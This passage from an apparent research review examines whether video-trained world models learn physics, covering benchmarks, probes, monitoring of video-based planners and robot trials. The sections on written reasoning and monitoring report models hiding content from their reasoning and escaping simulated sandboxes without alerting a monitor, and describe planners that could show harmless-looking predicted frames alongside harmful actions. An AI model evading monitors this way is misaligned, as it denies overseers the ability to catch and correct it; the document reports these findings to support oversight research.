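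This is evidence of transfer from passive video to planning. But adding ordinary text or captioned images also helped, so part of the benefit came from something other than motion. The model sampled its general video at one frame a second and encoded each frame separately. Video sampled this way can show how a view changes as a camera moves through a building, but shows very little of how objects push and strike one another.

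Hwang and colleagues started with Qwen3-1.7B, a model that had already finished its text training, which is closer to the situation most developers face. They trained it on 64.4 billion visual tokens from video clips, each with 16 frames spanning about 80 seconds. They then gave this model and an otherwise identical one without the video training the same instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, on 3.9 million images. Two more versions learned to caption the current frame or the next one instead of predicting visual tokens. Average scores, in percent, were as follows.

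| Training before instruction tuning | Video tests | Image tests | Text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
| Caption the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Caption the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Predict the next visual token | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

Raw video did at least as well as captions on every average, but the gains on individual tests don't suggest that the model had learned about motion. Scores rose by 8.2 points on reading charts and 6.4 on scanned documents, but by only 1.5 on the video test of fine-grained timing. The training task probably explains much of this, because the next visual token is nearly always a neighbouring patch of the same frame. Only one prediction in several hundred is about the next frame. The caption results are weak evidence that predicting what comes next is useful, since captioning the next frame helped with images far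 more than captioning the current one.

The small gain on text is probably noise. Instruction tuning on images hurt both models' arithmetic and reasoning, and scores on one set of reasoning problems differed by 11.7 points between tuning runs that started from the same model.

The visual gains also came early. After 30% of the video training, or 19.5 billion tokens, the image average had risen by 4.9 points and the video average by 3.1. Neither changed by more than half a point over the remaining 45 billion tokens. More video of the same kind would probably add little for a model of this size, but the plateau may be due more to the five-second gap between frames than to video itself.

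### Changing the frame rate

Neither language-model experiment tests dense video, since both sampled at most one frame a second. No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models on the same footage at different frame rates and then tested what they learned about physics. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions about video.

*Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second* (2025) describes a language model built to take in 16 frames of video a second, where two or fewer is usual. Compressing the frames too early removed fine detail about motion and made the model worse, which suggests that the model was using that detail. Yet when the researchers gave the trained model fewer distinct frames and repeated them to fill the gaps, its score on Video-MME, a broad test of video understanding, hardly fell. This may reflect a weakness in the test,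 since *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) argues that models can do well on current video benchmarks without a high frame rate. If so, training on dense video could produce a real improvement that these benchmarks would miss.

Other studies change the frame rate only when they test a finished model. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026), going from two to four frames a second added one point on a test of motion, while a change in training added 3.3 points with the frame rate unchanged. *Moment-Video* (2026) uses questions about very brief events and tries rates up to 16 frames a second. More frames generally helped, but for some models the benefit peaked at five or eight frames a second. Human reviewers judged that, at eight frames a second, more than nine in ten of the samples they checked contained enough evidence to answer the question. The open models tested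 answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly, so missing frames were clearly not the main problem. These results are weak evidence about dense training, though, because a model trained on sparse frames may never have learned to use the extra ones.

*Time Blindness* (2025) trained models on videos that look like noise in any single frame and whose content appears only through motion. People identified the content more than 95% of the time at 20 to 30 frames a second, 59% of the time at ten and never at one. The four language models in the test, all now old, scored zero at every frame rate, and models trained on 1,100 of these videos still scored zero. The dataset was small and the task artificial, but the result suggests that some model designs can't use motion, however much of it the footage contains.

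Video generators handle motion better, but they too can lose it before learning begins, when a compressor reduces the number of time steps. Dense footage is then of little use for fast events. *LikePhys* (2025) finds that most generators make fewer physical errors when they produce more frames, although this tests longer clips, not denser ones. Five of the six models in the earthquake experiment compress 24 frames a second to six internal steps a second, and SANA compresses them to three. Li and colleagues found that the models could follow shaking only up to about half that internal rate, or roughly three cycles a second for the five and one and a half for SANA.

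A controlled comparison would also have to give up breadth for density. Hwang's 64.4 billion tokens cover about 155,000 hours of video at one frame every five seconds, but would cover only about 1,300 hours at 24 frames a second with the same number of tokens per frame. Garrido's results with 128 hours suggest that 1,300 hours could be enough for simple regularities, such as the fact that hidden objects still exist. Kang's results suggest that it could be too little for unusual combinations of objects, where a robot would most need help.

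## Tests of physical prediction and visual planning in finished models

Few outsiders can retrain a commercial video model, but anyone with access can test its output. These tests cover the systems people use, although they can't show which part of the training is responsible for the results. The best video generators get many everyday scenes roughly right but do badly on measurements of motion. Planning results are harder to interpret because some models get several tries and others get help from a language model.

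### Four ways to score a model's physics

Testers have four main ways to decide whether a model has got the physics right:

- They can film a real experiment, give the model the opening, and compare its continuation with what happened. This ties the test to reality, but it marks down a video that shows a different and equally possible outcome.
- They can measure the generated video itself, for example by tracking a ball and checking that it speeds up as it falls. This needs no real footage, but it works only for quantities that software can read from the pixels.
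- They can ask people or AI models to judge whether the video looks right. Judges can handle almost any scene, but they miss small errors and sometimes see errors that aren't there.
- They can show the model a clip and ask about it. This also works for models that only watch video, though a model may find the answer without using any physics.

### Physics-IQ and its audit

Physics-IQ, released in 2025, compares videos generated by models with footage of 66 real experiments in mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives a text description and either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, then generates the remaining five seconds.

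The score combines four comparisons: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how much the pixels differ. For the first, software divides the area that moved in both videos by the area that moved in either. Two takes of the same real experiment never match exactly, so a model gets full marks if its video matches a real take as closely as the real takes match each other. If the real takes overlap by 0.8 and the model's video overlaps by 0.4, the model gets half marks for this comparison.

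In June 2026, a team that included two of the benchmark's creators published an audit, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026). It found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. One described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, when only the brush turned. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the effect being tested counted towards the score. The team refined 57.6% of the samples, rewrote the prompts to suit each model, and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally.

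The changes reordered the six generators tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, behind xAI's Grok Imagine and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs of models swapped places. The best revised score was 34.8 out of 100, so the new order matters less than how far every model scored below a second take of the real experiment.

OpenAI's Sora 2 shows how much a physics score can depend on things other than physics. Better prompts doubled its score on the original scale, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera stopped wandering. With the old prompts, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, but only 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop. OpenAI may have changed the model or its serving setup, in which case a safety assessment based on the October version would have been out of date within months.

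### Measuring the laws directly

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight video generators without using reference footage. For each of 40 tasks, they had an image generator draw the opening frame, wrote a prompt describing the experiment, and had each video generator produce four clips, for a total of 1,280. Software then tracked the objects and checked whether they obeyed the relevant physical law. Most checks use ratios, so the software doesn't need to know how many pixels make a metre.

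One task involves a ball thrown at 45 degrees. At launch speed *v* and gravity *g*, the ball should reach a height *H* = *v*²/4*g* and land at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, so *H*/*R* is always 1/4. If the ball in a clip rises 120 pixels and lands 400 pixels away, the ratio is 0.30. The error is 0.05, and the formula 1/(1 + error/0.10) gives a score of 0.67. A second score covers the shape of the path, whether the horizontal speed stays constant, and whether the vertical speed changes steadily. The physics score *P* is the average of the two scores, expressed out of 100.

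The final score is 0.15*C* + 0.85*P*, where *C* is an AI model's rating, also out of 100, of whether the clip shows the experiment clearly and consistently. If *C* is below 80, *P* counts as zero. The best model on this task, MiniMax H3, scored 39.01, which works out to a *P* of about 30. A ball would score that low on the ratio alone only if it rose nearly half as far as it travelled, or hardly rose at all. Some of the shortfall may come from measurement failures, because a clip also gets zero for anything the software can't read.

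Across all 40 tasks, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. The average task scores by domain are as follows.

| Domain | Tasks | Seedance 2.5 | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids at rest and floating objects | 3 | 74 | 68 |
| Sandpiles and draining containers | 2 | 69 | 51 |
| Pendulums | 4 | 72 | 50 |
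| Surface tension and thick liquids | 4 | 55 | 45 |
| Light and perspective | 5 | 64 | 40 |
| Rolling, friction and balance | 6 | 50 | 40 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 6 | 48 | 32 |
| Falls, throws and collisions | 5 | 46 | 28 |
| Melting and freezing | 5 | 62 | 20 |

The models did best on tasks whose answers could be learned from a still picture. All eight scored at least 93 on connected vessels, in which water settles at the same level on both sides. In free fall, the distances covered in successive equal time intervals should grow in the ratio 1:3:5. The average free-fall score was only 26.6, even though every clip passed the consistency check. This is the kind of motion models should learn from dense video. Wan 2.2 and the Cosmos 3 models generate 16 to 24 frames a second and have presumably trained on similar footage, so dense sampling has evidently not been enough.

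In the hardest task, a floating block of ice with a stone inside melts. While it floats, the ice displaces enough water to support the stone's weight. Once the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume, so the water level should fall. All eight models got a physics score of zero on this task. In many failures on the hard tasks, the model didn't set up the experiment properly, so the clip never reached the physics being tested. Only 56.9% of clips for the ten hardest tasks passed the consistency check, compared with 89.4% for the 15 easiest.

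The measuring software seems sound under clean conditions, since animations with correct physics scored 97.5 on average. On generated clips, it ranked pairs of videos the same way as a human rater 52% of the time. By comparison, two people agreed only 57% of the time, and an AI model that judged the clips directly agreed with the human rater 43% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested no models from Google or OpenAI, so Veo 3.1, Gemini Omni and Sora 2 have no score on this test. Genie 4 came out three weeks after the test. The highest score among the eight models tested was 57.76, but the best model available may do better.

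### Human and machine judges

The largest human study covers one of those missing models. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate 2,000 clips from eight generators, and kept the ratings of the 352 who passed their quality checks. Each person rated about a dozen clips from 1 to 5 on general qualities, such as whether objects kept their shape, and on the two to four physical laws that applied to each clip. Wan 2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for first at 3.28. Wan scored slightly higher on solid objects, and Veo scored much higher on fluids. Across all eight models, solid objects got the lowest ratings (2.79, against 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for light), which fits the trouble with contact in the training experiments.

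These ratings provide little evidence about prediction because the prompts state the outcome. Lin and colleagues changed "a ball rolls across a table", for example, to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This makes the ratings fairer, since everyone knows what should happen, but a model can do well by drawing the fall convincingly without predicting it.

AI judges are cheaper than people but much less reliable. People gave a Veo clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror 4.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 2.2 because it mistakenly treated the reflected spout pointing away from the real one as an error. Claude Opus 4.7 instead overrated clips by 14.5% on average, or 34.3% when it had to write out its reasoning first. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on the human ratings came much closer to people's scores, but they tested it only on Veo's clips. A developer who used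 a lenient judge to filter synthetic footage for training robots would let physically impossible events through.

### Questions about a clip

In June 2025 Meta released three tests for models that process video. People score between 85% and 95% on them, according to Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025).

IntPhys 2 tests four rules: objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through one another. Several V-JEPA models scored close to chance on it. More recent work uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer from a model's internal activity. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on video generators and on models that process video without generating it scored between about 55% and 68%, where guessing would score 50%. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*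 (November 2026) reports about 58% for the largest V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the same model identified which of four visual styles a clip had about 98% of the time. The model therefore clearly encodes information about the scenes, but not in a way that makes possible and impossible ones easy to tell apart.

A probe has to learn from labelled examples, so its score isn't directly comparable with a test of the model's own surprise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most surprise tests average the model's surprise over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so the model may be reacting to something other than the broken rule. This problem may also apply to V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys.

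CausalVQA tests how well language models that accept video answer questions about cause and effect in real footage, including what would have happened if something had been different and what someone should do next to reach a goal. Meta found that the models were increasingly good at describing what had happened but struggled with what might happen next or could have happened instead. One would expect this gap from Pearl's hierarchy, which separates association from counterfactuals. But the finding is 18 months old, and language models have improved so much since that it is a poor guide to current ones.

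A high score on such questions may come from shortcuts. Meta's third test, MVPBench, pairs nearly identical videos that have the same question but opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that answers from the question alone would score zero. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) argues that even well-controlled tests can't fully distinguish an understanding of physics from a general ability to follow change over time.

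### Mazes and other visual puzzles

A video generator can also attempt a planning task by generating a video of the solution. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze without crossing the walls, and treated the resulting video as its answer. Veo 3 had no special training for this. On mazes of 5×5 cells, at least one of its ten attempts was correct 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

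The improvement between the two versions is large, but ten attempts is generous. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 14% of single attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. Needing several attempts is fine for a maze, because a simple program can pick out the one that stays between the walls. A robot planning to move a stack of plates has no such program, so it would need either a much better first attempt or a reliable way to reject bad ones.

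Researchers have since built much larger collections of puzzles. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) contains over 10 million synthetic clips from 200 kinds of task, many of them physical, though some, such as sudoku, are not. Gao and colleagues tested both ordinary Wan 2.2 and a version trained on this suite, which gives a rough idea of whether practice at puzzles carries over to physics. With the puzzle training, the average score rose only from 35.7 to 37.8, but scores on individual tasks changed much more. The score on the reflection of light rose from 0 to 96, while the score on bouncing balls fell from 86 to 0. The model seems to have gained some skills and lost others, without any general improvement in its physics.

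Success on small puzzles also may not extend to bigger ones. The failures in *ViDecide* suggest that a model can learn what solutions look like without learning a procedure for finding them.

### Genie 4

Most of these tests use clips a few seconds long that nobody can influence once they start. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, generates a world in real time while a user moves through it. The user can also type to change the weather, add characters or set off events. Hadsell and colleagues call it DeepMind's most realistic and interactive world model yet, and describe scenes in which objects collide, water flows and one event plausibly leads to another. At launch only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November Google began opening it to AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie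 4 is now available*).

Accounts differ on how long a scene lasts. DeepMind gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), repeats a figure from The Verge of up to two minutes of coherent scenes, twice as long as in the public version of Genie 3. The first figure may be the length of session Google offers, and the second how long a world stays coherent. NeurIPS's earlier *Genie 3* already described that model as consistent for minutes, so these claims depend heavily on what counts as consistent. A minute or two is too short to rehearse most household jobs from start to finish.

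DeepMind acknowledges that visual details shift and that objects may not keep their state or position. These problems get worse in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, and as the user moves around. Interactions among several independent characters also remain difficult. These are serious weaknesses in a simulator for robots, which would need objects to stay where they left them.

Gemini Omni, one of Google's general-purpose Gemini models, provides the basis for how the world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models interpret the user's requests and plan what should happen. 虎嗅网 identifies the planner as Gemini 3.8 Flash and gives the example of a kitchen stove fire, which should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes the steps of a task and sends them to Genie 4 as captions while the scene unfolds.

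This arrangement makes Genie 4 more useful but much weaker as evidence about learning from video. If the sprinklers come on because a language model wrote that they should, the causal knowledge may have come from text. DeepMind has released demonstrations of Genie 4 but no measured physics scores. A test with the Gemini planner switched off would show how much of the cause and effect comes from the video model.

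### What a bad video reveals, and what a good one doesn't

A model that generates a physically impossible video may still have the relevant knowledge. It may have misinterpreted the prompt, as Sora 2 seems to have done, or it may encode knowledge of physics that its videos don't show, as *The Invisible Hand of Physics* argues. The earthquake lamps show that a little further training can be enough to turn bad videos into good ones.

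A developer who tests robots inside generated video, as Google DeepMind has done with Veo, needs the video to be accurate because its errors become errors in the simulation. But for an evaluator assessing whether a model could become dangerous, inaccurate video is only weak evidence of safety, because a modest amount of further training might bring out knowledge the model already encodes.

Good videos can also mislead. The model may have copied a similar training clip, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, or followed a prompt that described the outcome. It may also pass the test and still get important physics wrong. The 45-degree throw test doesn't depend on the strength of gravity, so a ball that fell as slowly as it would on the Moon could get full marks. A robot that learned to catch from such clips would close its hand too late, because on Earth the ball would arrive in about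 40% of the time it took in the clips.

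## What is represented inside video models and whether their plans can be read

A model's output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned, so researchers also study the activity inside the network. They can now read several physical quantities from video models but know much less about how the models use them. This also matters for oversight, because a supervisor who could read a machine's plan might stop a harmful action before it happens. No published study seems to have measured how well people or general-purpose AI models can do this by inspecting a video-based planner's predictions.

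### Probes and interventions

As a clip passes through a network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether a layer contains information about speed, a researcher runs clips with known speeds through the network and trains a probe to recover the speed from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

*v̂* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the activations, and *v̂* is the estimated speed. Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*, not the network. If the probe works on new clips, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

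The network may still not use the information a probe finds in its activations. A passenger can estimate a car's speed from the tyre noise, but changing the noise would not change the speed. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by altering the activations and checking whether its prediction changes. If they shift the activations towards "moving left" and the model then predicts a ball further to the left, the information affects the prediction. In Pearl's terms, a probe finds an association, while altering the activations is an intervention.

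### What probes find in V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. The tests used simulated clips of a single moving ball and the possible and impossible videos of IntPhys. Probes could read speed and the size of an acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, the accuracy of probes for impossible events jumped from near chance to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell, so a supervisor who probed only the final layer would miss some of the information available in the middle ones.

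In V-JEPA 2, the features that encode direction overlapped with those that separate possible from impossible events no more than random features would. The model therefore doesn't seem to store an object's velocity once and reuse it for every calculation, as a conventional physics engine does.

Joseph and colleagues tested which connections mattered in the layers where direction first appears. They blocked short-range attention, the step in which each patch of video takes in information from its neighbours, and measured how well probes could still read direction. An *R*² of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average.

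| Attention blocked | Direction (*R*²) | Possible or impossible (%) | Still-image recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, over shorter ranges | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

These connections help to compute motion, since blocking them barely affected results on still images. Blocking connections to nearby moments reduced the detection of impossible events almost to chance but left direction mostly readable. The block in the last row had nearly the opposite effect. This is further evidence that the model does not detect impossible events using the motion direction that probes can read.

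Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the encoded direction. Shifting the activations along a single probe's axis left an average error of more than 80°, hardly better than the 90° expected from random guessing. Shifting them along dozens of axes at once brought the error below half a degree. But the team measured this error with a probe, not by V-JEPA 2's subsequent predictions, so the experiment shows that researchers can rewrite the direction encoded in the network, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. The experiment also did not cover contact, force or models that generate video.

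### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can contain accurate information about motion without having learned the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Given only positions, the model made nearly perfect predictions for unseen solar systems, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

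Vafa and colleagues then examined how the model generalized from a little new data, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the system. For an orbit, that means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They train the model further on each task and check whether it treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. When there are finitely many states and each answer is yes or no, the two scores are:

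- respecting state = *P*(same answer | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − *P*(same answer | different states)

For orbits, which vary continuously, the researchers compared the model's answers with those of a reference model that received the true state. Over 100 tasks, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. An ordinary probe could not have shown this, because it might find several descriptions of the state in the activations but can't identify which one the model uses on a new task.

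In the most striking test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law gives this force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For the reference model, the program found Newton's law every time.

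The test was probably harder than it looks, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass. The training data therefore contained little information about *m*₁, just as footage of a pushed crate doesn't show its weight. But that would not explain why distance was missing from the formula.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests a reason. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. But when the researchers trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but the set of legal next moves right. The model had retained the information needed for the next move, but not the whole position. A video model trained only to predict the next frames could similarly fail to represent mass or friction when appearance is enough to predict those frames well. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this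 as the difference between fitting what happens next, as Kepler did with his ellipses, and capturing the mechanism that explains it.

Models can avoid this failure. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data. The pretrained generators in the earthquake experiment also adjusted a lamp's swing for rods longer and shorter than any in their training.

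### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning gives a supervisor the most direct account of why the model acts as it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and safety organisations, calls this a unique opportunity but warns that it may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of this fragility in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

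凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's main figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

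In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, and the Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. The sandbox result is the most relevant to robots, because if a robot's planner writes nothing, its supervisor also has little except the robot's actions to judge.

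Video training may not speed up the decline of written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing anything down, and Tong and colleagues found that adding video barely changed how well a model predicts text. For robots, a bigger limitation of written reasoning is that words leave out most of the movement. In the Genie 4 robotics demonstration, a language model writes the steps of the task, but a step such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how fast the arm should move or how close it may come to someone's hand.

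### Predicted frames

Predicted video can show that movement in a form anyone can watch. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares the frames that a world action model predicts with what a simulated robot's camera records after each short sequence of actions. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the typical squared error was about a ninth of the error from just repeating the last frame. In one failed run, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order. In another failed run, in a scene with randomised conditions, the prediction didn't match what happened.

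A supervisor could have stopped the run with the misplaced blocks, but could not have learned the cause of the mistake from the frames. The model might have misinterpreted the instruction or copied a common sequence from its training data. A frame shows an expected outcome, but not the goal behind it or the alternatives the model passed over.

The predicted frame may not even influence the action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes one design in which a video model generates a future frame and a separate network works out how to get there, so the frame helps determine the action. Other models generate frames and actions together, and some predict video only during training, which can leave a supervisor with no predicted video to watch. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) finds that even when actions do draw on predicted frames, how much they depend on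 the near or distant future changes during a task. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), most such systems stop using the prediction once they have produced the actions, so they don't check whether events are following it.

A supervisor also cannot rely on a video looking right. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* gives an example in which a sharp video shows a robot arm reaching its target, but the action fails when the robot carries it out. Another model's blurred, ghosted video leads to the best available action. In a simulated pushing task, video quality did not separate good decisions from bad ones, but a check based on the model's error and how well its training data covered the possible actions did. Decisions that passed the check had an average regret (the shortfall from the best available action) of 0.06, compared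 with 0.38 for those that failed.

### Latent rollouts

V-JEPA 2's robot planner compares predicted and desired states as lists of numbers. To inspect the predicted states, a supervisor needs probes for particular quantities or a decoder, a network that turns the numbers into pictures. A decoder can mislead by adding details that the planner never had. If the numbers don't record whether a mug is full, the decoder still has to draw the mug, and will probably draw whatever was common in its training images. A supervisor who sees an empty mug might then approve a fast movement. The decoder could also leave out something that the planner uses, or draw a familiar scene for a state unlike any in its training.

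Some information may be missing from the latent state before decoding starts. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a latent target based on a single frame cannot carry an object's velocity at that moment, because a still picture shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. A decoded picture of a cup at the edge of a table would look the same whether the cup was at rest or sliding off. Separating motion from position in the latent state fixed this and improved planning.

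Developers can also design models to be easier to read. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) adds a separate set of tokens to a video generator. These tokens start from a JEPA model's forecast and change as the video is generated. Adding them raised scores on Physics-IQ Verified by 1.5 to 6.3 points in models whose further training excluded the benchmark's videos. A program could also use the tokens to choose the most promising of ten candidate videos before any was finished. However, a person can't read the tokens directly as a program can, because they still contain JEPA features.

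### Measured monitoring of a video-based planner

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. Its monitor, Safe-Guard, is a small network between a world action model and the robot. It takes in the camera views, the robot's state, the proposed commands and the frames that the model predicts for them. If the estimated risk is too high, the robot retreats and the model proposes different commands. To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered the actions in expert demonstrations, carried them out and recorded what went wrong, such as collisions and dropped objects.

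In simulation, Safe-Guard cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. Another monitor, which predicts outcomes in latent form, cut it to 15.3%. These results only roughly compare monitoring frames with monitoring latent states, because the two systems also differ in other ways. On a real robot arm, Safe-Guard reduced staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 trials.

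On 300 questions about whether a proposed action was dangerous, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, while the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.5% and 63.3%. The general-purpose models received the camera views and commands but no predicted frames, examples or rules about what counts as a hazard, so the test didn't measure whether seeing a planner's predictions would help them. Other tests of AI monitors haven't measured this either. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) finds that general-purpose models can warn of danger before it happens, but those models watched recordings of what the robot had seen, not its predictions.

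All of these hazards were also accidents. A planner that had learned to get past its monitor would be harder to catch, since it might produce harmless-looking frames alongside harmful actions. To measure that risk, researchers could train some planners to do this, then compare how often reviewers catch them when they see only the actions, when they also see predicted frames, and when they also see decoded latent states.

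## Robot trials of video-trained planning and control

Robot trials are the most direct test of whether robots can use what models learn from video to act. In the best published trials, robots with video-trained models succeed somewhat more than half the time at simple tasks they have not practised. But most trials compare complete systems that differ in many ways, so they are better evidence of what the robots can do than of how much the video training contributed.

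### How V-JEPA 2 plans

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is a useful example because Meta trained it on video and robot data in separate stages. After training the encoder on a million hours of internet video, Meta froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the encoded scene changes when a robot arm moves. The recordings came from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. They include failures as well as successes, and Meta used no labels for the task or its outcome. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes.

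The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls an arm by repeating a loop:

1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions at random.
3. Predict the encoded scene that each action would produce.
4. Score each action by the distance between its predicted scene and the encoded goal.
5. Draw new candidates close to the best ones and score those, for ten rounds in all.
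6. Carry out the action that the search settles on, take a new picture and start again.

The planner looks for the action *a* that minimises |*P*(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *g*|, where *z* is the encoded current image, *s* is the arm's state and *g* is the encoded goal.

The same method can search over sequences of several actions, but in the tests that Assran and colleagues timed, it looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. In effect, the planner picks whichever small movement makes the scene look most like the goal picture. This works for reaching towards a point but not for moving a cup across a table, because the arm has to fetch the cup first. For those tasks the researchers did much of the planning themselves by supplying three pictures, which showed the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. The planner had four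 steps for the first picture, ten for the second and four for the third.

The loop also uses little information about motion. At this stage the encoder processes each frame separately, the robot clips run at four frames a second, and the arm finishes each movement before the planner chooses the next. The trials therefore test whether video training produces a useful description of a scene, but they provide little evidence about whether it teaches a model about fast movement or impact.

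### What the arms managed to do

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any new data there. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot behaviour and had learned from more than a million recordings, and Cosmos, an earlier NVIDIA video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained both further on Droid and ran each task ten times per laboratory. Success rates, in percent, were as follows.

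| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a held cup | 75 | 15 | 60 | not tested |
| Move a held box | 75 | 70 | 70 | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

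These are good results for so little robot data, but with only 20 trials, a score of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers set up each task. The arm grasped the box in only 25% of the grasping trials, but it picked the box up and put it in the right place in 65% of the longer trials, which used extra goal pictures.

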